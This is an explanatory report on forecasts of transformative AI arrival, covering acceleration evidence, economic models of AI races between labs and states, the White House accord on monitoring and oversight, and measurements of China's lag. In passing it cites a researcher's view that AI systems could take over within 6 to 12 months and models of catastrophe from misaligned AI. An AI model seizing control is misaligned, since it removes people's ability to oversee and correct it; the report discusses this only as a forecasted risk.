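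The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the acceleration. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. This method rewards a model for good answers. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later and so caught up with OpenAI.

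Other data fit the first half of this account. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the ECI, found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not targeted it.

METR also partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it gives other causes the larger role in late 2025 and credits AI with most of the acceleration only in autumn 2026. They therefore disagree about a few months for which most of the data is secret. If nostalgebraist is right about those months as well, the main reason for moving the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027 disappears, and the August dates are the better guide.

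### The fall in pretraining loss

New evidence came twelve days after that forecast, in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers usually keep these figures secret. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen, so lower is better.

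Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR. All had predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity had been falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%. The usual scaling laws imply that the decline in loss would slow, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

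If AI-assisted research caused the break, forecasts that assume steady progress in algorithms put arrival too late. This applies most clearly to Cotra's 2020 report, in which the required compute halves on a fixed schedule. METR's eight-parameter model extrapolates from the rates of February 2026, just when the break occurred. Pachocki expects more to come, and thinks a burst of advances in pretraining, made partly with AI, could begin as soon as 2027.

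In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026, its president described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its problems and applied the accumulated ideas with computing power that was already available. Releasing two years of stored progress over six months, on top of the usual progress, would look like a fivefold acceleration. The failed years would also have made the earlier trend unusually slow. If gw is right, the forecast dates move earlier once, and the sevenfold rate does not last.

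The loss data also give little information about the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. These stages can matter a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

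The discrepancy has now reversed, since loss has broken its trend and the ECI has not. In December, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how well they use the extra text they generate while working on a problem. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they present this only as a hypothesis. Until somebody explains the gap, the sevenfold faster fall in loss is no reason to cut the expected wait for TAI to a seventh, though it does make it harder to believe that OpenAI's progress is about to stall.

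The AI Futures Project has not yet used these data in a forecast. After the 10 November update, it turned to proposals for slowing frontier AI development.

### Surveys, forecasting platforms and what they assume

Surveys give much later dates. The 2023 survey with medians of 2047 and 2116 had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. The 2047 median is for when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 2060. The survey is a poor guide three years later because the median had moved 13 years in one year and the answers predate reasoning models and useful coding agents.

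The survey asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. That presumably rules out a nuclear war, but it is less clear whether it rules out a treaty that halts AI development, so each respondent had to decide.

The December 2025 aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts, which has a median of 2030 for artificial general intelligence, contains no such instruction. It also combines questions with different milestones. One of the best-known Metaculus questions requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, do well on knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a model car. An AI could do all AI research and still not meet these requirements because it lacked good robot hands.

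| Forecast | Milestone | Median or range | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report, 2020 | TAI affordable to train | 2052 | Not modelled; spending keeps growing |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption of science |
| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 | Mixture of race, slowdown and pause |
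| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 | Current growth continues |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | As fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Only the aggregate clearly averages over policies. The others mostly describe a world without a pause, but none covers what happens if the US–China rivalry weakens. The AI Futures Model simulates one leading developer, with no Chinese competitor to make it hurry. Competition affects its results only through the inputs, mainly the forecast of the leader's compute. If American companies spend so much on chips partly because they fear China, the forecast dates already include some of that fear's effect.

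None of these forecasts includes a second date for a world with a treaty, a pause or a US–China war. Such conditional forecasts would be the most direct evidence on how much a pause delays TAI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) comes closest in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writing that timelines become longer if companies or governments limit the pace, but gives no number.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His post also collects other people's views after the METR assessment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These people have all read the same few reports and one another's reactions, so their forecasts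 are not independent.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence, because they see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

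The Redwood Research figures support the chasm, at least in software, but they also suggest how AI research might avoid it. Much of the work inside an AI company produces results that can be checked, such as a lower loss or a faster program, and the company can adopt improvements without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. The difficulty is research taste, because choosing a direction is open-ended. In early results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests AI on such choices, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks whose outcomes the testers could verify.

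Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines a "diffusion gap" in his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. The gap runs from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the point when AI does half of all knowledge work. Alexander gives a 25% chance that it is shorter than three years. It could close quickly if a superintelligent AI organised its own adoption, or slowly if regulations blocked adoption and the AI was not clever enough to get around them.

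How much this changes the date of TAI depends on the milestone. If the first such AI appeared at the start of 2028, Alexander's estimate implies a 75% chance that AI would still be doing less than half of knowledge work three years later. A forecaster who dates TAI by its effects on the economy should therefore add several years to most of the dates above. If the milestone is when a developer first builds the system, slow institutions matter only where they hold up AI research itself, for example by delaying permits for data centres.

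## Economic models of how much competition adds to speed

Forecasts of how fast AI can develop do not show how much of the speed comes from rivalry. Economists study this with models in which several developers each choose their own pace. A developer who speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger, so each developer goes faster than they would if they all chose a pace together. Most of these models show only the direction of the effect. One model, by Li Gan, gives its size in months, but it assumes how long a race would take.

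### From patent races to AI races

Suppose two firms want the same patent. If one spends more and finishes a month earlier, the public gets the invention a month earlier. That firm is also more likely to win the patent, but this is worth nothing to the two firms together, because one of them would have won it anyway. Both firms therefore spend more on speed than they would have if they had agreed on their spending together.

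Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz built early models of such races around 1980, in which firms choose their spending only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes later models in which firms can watch each other's progress. A firm that falls behind may then overtake its rival or become discouraged, so the pace depends on how close the race is.

None of those early models included a disaster that strikes the winner and the losers alike. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016, added one. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success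 is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams know each other's capability, it rises to 67%, because a team that is only just ahead has to drop most of its precautions to stay there.

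When no team knows anyone's capability, all of them cut safety by the same amount, so they finish in the same order. They presumably all finish sooner, but the model can't predict how much sooner because capability minus safety (c − s) is a score with no unit of time.

### From research share to arrival date

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs during the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Each lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research, and keeps the shares constant. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and grows as in Gan's model of agreements:

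dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

As before, ε is one half and compute K doubles every six months, so (xK)^ε doubles every year if the research share x stays constant.

To find the arrival date, divide both sides by φ(F) and add up from F = 0 to F = 1. The left side becomes the total amount of research that the technology requires, which is the same however fast a lab works. The right side becomes the research a lab has accumulated by its arrival date T, in months, and is proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1). Gan assumes that a lab with a research share of 50% arrives after 18 months. A lab with any other share has to accumulate the same total, so

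√x × (2^(T/12) − 1) = √0.5 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Solving for T gives

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x))

With a share of 25%, the square root is 1.41 and T is 22.1 months. With a share of about 0.06%, which the labs would choose under a common rule, T is 69 months.

Halving the lab's share of compute lengthens the time from 18 months to 22.1 months, which is much less than double. Research has diminishing returns, so half the compute still gives 71% of the pace, and the lab would take 25.5 months if compute did not grow. Because compute does grow, a slower lab does more of its work later, with more chips, which shortens the time further.

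Growth in compute matters far more when the share given to capability research is tiny. A lab that gave 0.06% would need about 43 years if its compute stayed constant. But over 69 months of growth, its compute increases almost 2,900-fold, so by the end it devotes over three times as much compute to capability research as a racing lab did at the start. Once the share is this small, cutting it to a quarter of its size adds only about another year. A rule that also stopped the growth of compute would delay arrival much longer.

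The formula for T does not include φ(F), the term for AI's help with AI research. φ(F) affects how long a race takes, but Gan fixes that at 18 months, so the strength of this feedback does not change how much later a slower lab arrives.

### How the labs choose their share

In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs have at stake. Delay makes a catastrophe less likely if the extra safety research reduces the risk by more than running dangerous systems for longer increases it. Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month", which is 8.3% at a research share of 50%.

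A common rule for all the labs keeps slowing them down until the value of a month falls to their discount rate, 0.25% a month. The rule can ignore the prize for commercial leadership, because one of the labs wins it at any speed. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75%. It also loses ground to its rivals with every month of delay, so its full threshold is

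N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, and π, which Gan sets at one half, is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With the contest strength, κ, at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

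| Situation | Share for capability research | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months |
| Three labs race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months |
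| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months |

(The 37 months come from putting Gan's research share into the formula for T.)

Gan attributes most of the difference between the race and the common rule to the contest for the prize. The other cause is the hazard that labs ignore. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference in the chance of catastrophe if Gan removes it first, and 39% if Gan removes it second. The order matters less for dates. Removing the contest adds 37 of the 51 months of delay if it is done first and 32 if it is done second, or roughly two-thirds either way.

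### What the 69 months depend on

The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 50% share is Gan's assumption. Gan then chose the contest strength that makes three racing labs want exactly that share, so the model is not evidence that a race would take 18 months. It shows only that, if labs race at this speed and the danger is as great as Gan assumes, they would jointly prefer to take 51 months longer. The calculation includes only the labs, so governments that agreed on a pause might choose quite a different pace.

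The racers are also companies, not countries. Gan got the 28-month figure for two labs by removing one lab while keeping the contest strength fitted to three, so it is not an estimate of how long a US–China race would take. Fitting the contest to two racers that each choose 50% gives a strength of about 0.13 and, by construction, 18 months again. At that strength, a year's head start would multiply a racer's odds by almost five. This may be closer to how governments see the stakes, but nobody has measured it.

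The fastest races in the table are the least realistic. A lab that puts 95% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety has none left to serve customers. This carries no penalty in the model, which leaves out revenue, but real labs need revenue to help pay for their chips.

The delay depends little on the assumed length of the race. In Gan's slow case, the race takes 36 months and the common rule takes 84, so the rule adds 48 months instead of 51. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. If the race takes 9 months at full speed, the common rule takes 63 months, a delay of 54.

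For a takeoff period under about 13 months, however, no contest strength makes labs settle on a 50% share, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months and a lab can avoid more of it by speeding up. At Gan's original contest strength, the labs in the 9-month case go to the 95% limit and finish in seven months.

The assumed risk of catastrophe affects the delay much more. The baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe under full-speed development, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project's example. If that chance is 25% instead, labs under a common rule put 0.72% of their compute into capability research. The formula then gives a takeoff period of 48 months, which reduces the delay from 51 months to 30.

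If the risk is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce a race at 50%, because labs would want to go faster than that even without a prize for speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although Gan points out that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. The delay from a common rule therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the people who set the rule think TED-AI is.

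### One cautious lab, or three open ones

A rule that binds only one lab achieves little. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. They then arrive after 20 months instead of 18, according to the formula.

Publishing everything has a much larger effect. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, speeding up wouldn't give a lab a lead, because its rivals would advance with it. The labs would also share a single hazard, so each would weigh the danger against the benefit as it would under a common rule. Gan concludes that fully open labs would slow to the coordinated pace, which means 69 months in the baseline.

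This is surprising because people usually expect shared ideas to speed up research, an effect the model leaves out. Gan averages the labs' contributions, so three open labs with a 50% share advance no faster than one closed lab with the same share. If their contributions added up without duplication, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to 12.5. Openness would then delay arrival only if the labs responded by doing much less research.

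Labs that publish their research might still race. As Gan acknowledges, a lab can keep a head start by publishing late, and it can keep some of its research private. The model also leaves out Chinese developers. If only American labs published, they would still be competing with Chinese developers, who would have access to their findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

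The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Each lab still gains as much from arriving early. Turning the four layers into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility, would make the controls compulsory but still let each company set its own pace.

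In the model, more safety research makes transformative AI arrive slightly sooner. If audits led every lab to double its safety share from 5% to 10% of compute, development would become less dangerous, so racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 59%. The formula then gives an arrival time of 17 months instead of 18. With a safety share of 25%, labs would raise capability research to 75% and arrive after about 16 months. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%, because the extra safety research would reduce the risk more than the extra speed would increase it.

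Gan's model does not include auditing. If an auditor found a fault and the board stopped a training run until engineers fixed it, that lab would lose time. A few such stops could easily add up to more than the one or two months gained, but nobody knows how often they would happen.

### More rivals and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so the industry moves faster. Giving every firm more resources also always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier.

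Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by the policy school where two of the economists work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Extra resources switch between reducing and increasing risk at the same critical number. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make the outcome safer even though AGI arrives sooner.

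The NBER model predicts whether transformative AI arrives earlier or later, but not by how many months. Applying it to the US and China takes some care because splitting one industry into more firms leaves its total resources unchanged, whereas a second country adds its own chips and engineers. With those added resources, both of the model's effects point to an earlier date.

The two models differ on how rivals react when one firm slows down. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, with three or more labs, competitors may speed up if the prize is small compared with what they already have. With only two labs, the rival always responds to a small slowdown by slowing a little. If countries behave like these firms, China would slow down somewhat after an American slowdown. niplav assumed the same direction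 of effect in giving China four extra years without a rival, but neither model supports that number.

Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes hold back to free-ride on a rival's experiments. But in their model, a race to deploy too early becomes more likely when firms use similar technology, as American and Chinese developers largely do. And a follower who waits to copy the leader does not delay first arrival unless the leader waits too.

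### States that choose to race or pause

Some models treat countries as the players, but most of these leave out time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They reject this account of the stakes and argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They also warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so the payoffs can't be used to estimate how much racing speeds up development.

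*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Pausing is better for each state when the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the benefit of winning. This threshold is lower when the winner gains less of an advantage over the loser. A race is most likely when the two states are almost level. If the gap is wider, the leader may pause unilaterally while the other state carries on in the hope of overtaking it.

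Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause more attractive, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. As AI improves and that uncertainty shrinks, racing becomes more tempting just as superintelligence gets closer. Roussel and colleagues also see a trend that makes racing less tempting, since surveys and public statements suggest that people increasingly fear a loss of control.

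In this model, each country can race or pause but not choose a speed in between, and the model has no timeline. It predicts which scenario the two countries end up in, so it can help estimate the probability of a pause, but not when transformative AI would arrive in either scenario.

### Can the fear of catastrophe slow a race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even an enormous shared danger does not slow it. Each of two players can deploy AGI first or let the other do so. If it turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same loss D, so D cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player deploys as soon as the value of AGI reaches

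I / ((1 − 2S) × p)

where I is the cost of deployment, S is the follower's share of the benefits and p is the chance that the AGI is aligned. Deployment is worthwhile for the leader, taken on its own, only above

(I + (1 − p) × D) / ((1 − S) × p)

With I = 1, S = 0, p = 1/2 and D = 10, a player deploys at a value of 2, although deployment has a negative expected payoff until the value reaches 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". Raising D to 100 moves the region's upper end to 102 and leaves the lower end at 2.

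A player who distrusts the rival deploys even sooner. If D is 10 and the player thinks the rival's AGI has only a 45% chance of being aligned, the threshold falls from 2 to 1. In this case a larger D makes the player deploy sooner, because letting the rival go first looks more dangerous.

A developer that deploys at a lower value generally deploys earlier, but Tan leaves the optimal time to future research. The thresholds do not depend on how fast the value of AGI grows, so they cannot give a date. The model predicts only whether deployment comes earlier or later, and a developer may deploy a system some time after building it.

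Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about fear. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed speed within that range. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can keep pace with safety instead.

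The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player waits. In Tan's model, waiting lets the rival deploy now at the same level of risk, so it never makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader who stops gives safety time to catch up, and a rival who draws level has the same reason to stop. Which model fits the US and China better depends on whether each can see that the other has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

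Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a speed relative to a race. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety advance at speed 1 if they race and at speed g if they keep pace with safety, so any given capability takes 1/g times as long to reach without a race. If safety advanced at a quarter of the maximum speed (g = 1/4), 18 months of racing would become 72 months. This is close to Gan's 69 months only because of the value chosen here for g, since Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate it.

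At intermediate levels of risk, the same technology and payoffs can lead two firms either to race or to hold back, because each does what it expects the other to do. The paper is about firms but suggests that the results might also apply to the US and China. If so, a forecaster who knew the risks, the prizes and the speed of safety research would still have two possible dates, one for each outcome. The average of the two would be unlikely under either outcome.

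## Spending, past technology races and the US–China gap

American AI companies already compete with one another for customers, researchers and chips. If the US and China raced as states, their governments would add money, legal powers and perhaps military urgency to an already fast contest. Nobody has observed a race between states in AI, but spending figures show how far the commercial race has gone, and therefore how much more a government could add.

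### What companies already spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, based on plans Fortune listed in October. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses and offices, and some for buildings outside the US, but most of the growth comes from data centres and chips.

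The four companies' spending plans for 2026 amount to about 2.4% of American GDP in 2025, three times NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put NASA's peak at about 0.8% of GDP and the Manhattan Project's at 0.4%. In the economy of 2025, those shares would be about $244 billion and $122 billion a year.

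China spends far less on AI than the United States, and its government pays for a larger share. In June 2025 the South China Morning Post quoted a Bank of America estimate of $84–98 billion for Chinese AI investment that year, more than half of it from the government. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of what the four American companies spent. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a cheaper strategy that grew out of the chip shortage, in which Chinese companies build open-source models on technology that is merely good enough.

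Public money does not by itself make this a race to TAI. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Beijing backs the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them. Even on that account, Beijing is trying to win customers. Trying to reach TAI first would be a change of policy, and China's present pace does not reflect the effect of such a change.

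American officials talk about a race more openly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. But AI companies also have commercial reasons to hurry, since better models bring in more revenue, so most of the spending would probably continue if China dropped out of the race.

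### What a national project would add

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a US government project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. They assumed that the project would pool private companies' AI chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 needed and 500 times as much as the largest run at the time of the estimate.

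They checked the figure in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, on chips that give 30% more computation per dollar each year, would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

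If the compute in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a run of this size would otherwise happen around the end of the decade, so the project would bring it forward by about two years. Pooling the chips without any extra money would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and save about one year.

Skipping two years of compute growth does not bring TAI two years closer, because algorithms also have to improve. If compute accounts for a share s of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms keep to their own schedule, then

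time saved = s × years of compute growth skipped

If we assume that s is one half, the full project saves a year and pooling alone saves six months.

Gan's formula for the takeoff period gives a similar result. If the leader had 4.5 times as much compute from the start, and devoted the same share of it to capability research, an 18-month takeoff would shrink to about 11 months. A government that pooled the chips well before takeoff might also bring the start of takeoff forward by some months, so the total time saved could approach a year.

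Most of the money in Berg and Ho's estimate would no longer add to what companies are already spending. Their project would have spent $732 billion over three years, while the four companies are on course to spend about $1,150 billion in 2025 and 2026 alone. A government that wanted to go faster now would struggle to make much difference with money, but it could pool chips and use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to get power plants built sooner. A state-led American race would therefore probably bring transformative AI forward by a further six months to a year, mostly through pooling.

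Several things would reduce this. Developers need smaller trial runs before a large jump in scale, and Berg and Ho suspect this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than its developers expected. Governments tend to launch crash programmes in a crisis, and if that crisis were a war over Taiwan, the supply of advanced chips could collapse. The companies would also have to merge their staff, software and data centres, which would presumably take months.

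### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project took just under three years, from August 1942, when the US Army set up its engineering district, to the first test explosion in July 1945. The US started it out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany had given up on an industrial-scale effort in 1942. Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers showing how little the German physicists had achieved, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Work at Los Alamos did not slow down after either event, while the US was still at war with Japan. Accurately measuring China's lag in AI may therefore affect the pace of American development less than one would expect.

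Historians can document why the US hurried to build the atomic bomb, but they can only guess when it would have built one without the threat from Germany. Physicists in several countries saw the military use of fission within months of its discovery in December 1938, but in peacetime no government had an obvious reason to pay for the huge factories a bomb required. Historians have a firmer estimate of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test. They commonly put it at a year or two.

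Apollo is a better guide, because NASA had a schedule before the race to the Moon began. Its 1959 long-range plan put a crewed landing some time after 1970. Six weeks after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, President Kennedy called for a landing by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Taken literally, these dates imply that the race saved a year or more. The true saving could be much larger, since ambitious schedules tend to slip and President Eisenhower had declined to fund a landing. However, NASA drew up the 1959 plan after Sputnik, when the United States was already competing with the Soviet Union in space, so it doesn't show how long a landing would have taken without a rival.

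Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Moon landings had no paying customers, and the US stopped funding them after it won the race. AI has paying customers, which suggests that ending the US–China rivalry would delay transformative AI by much less than the absence of a Soviet rival would have delayed Apollo.

Both projects are also famous because they succeeded. Most people have forgotten the AI race between the US and Japan in the 1980s. Japan began its Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, spending about $1 billion on it over a decade. Neither programme came close to the machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. The engineers of 1942 and 1961 knew roughly what they had to build. If TAI still needs an idea that nobody has had, a crash programme may speed it up as little as the 1980s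 programmes did.

History therefore supports the claim that governments can speed up large engineering projects when they feel threatened, but forecasters cannot use it to work out how many months sooner a race would bring TAI.

### Measurements of China's lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the American model that matches the newest Chinese one and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with the ECI. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April of that year.

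The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has its own tests, some of them secret. CAISI (2026) used them on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made a similar comparison for Chinese open-weight models. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assessed the "raw capabilities lead". The newest figure comes from Ahmed (2026), who warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* about how the lag may change.

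| Measurement | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months |
| CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI's tests, all subjects | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI's tests, hacking only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
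| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 4–8 months |
| Ahmed | Late November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

niplav's guess of one year was too long by these measures, at least for 2026, though correcting it would hardly move the median first arrival.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests affects the estimated gap most. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but about level with the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, but not for secret ones. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

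Percentages can also hide a gap. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, in which each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% right and the American GPT-5.5 got 96%. The odds of a correct answer were therefore 9 to 1 for DeepSeek and 24 to 1 for GPT-5.5, a bigger difference than the six-point gap suggests. On a secret programming test, where neither model was close to a perfect score, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all subjects, CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

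There is reason to distrust headlines about a US–China AI gap of a few percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models trailing by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. State ownership is a concern, but the larger problem is that a percentage doesn't show how far behind China is in time. A 3% gap could be a month or most of a year, depending on how hard the tests are.

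Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, is the most extreme case. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. One of those American models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had come out only seven days earlier (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), so at face value the lag was a week.

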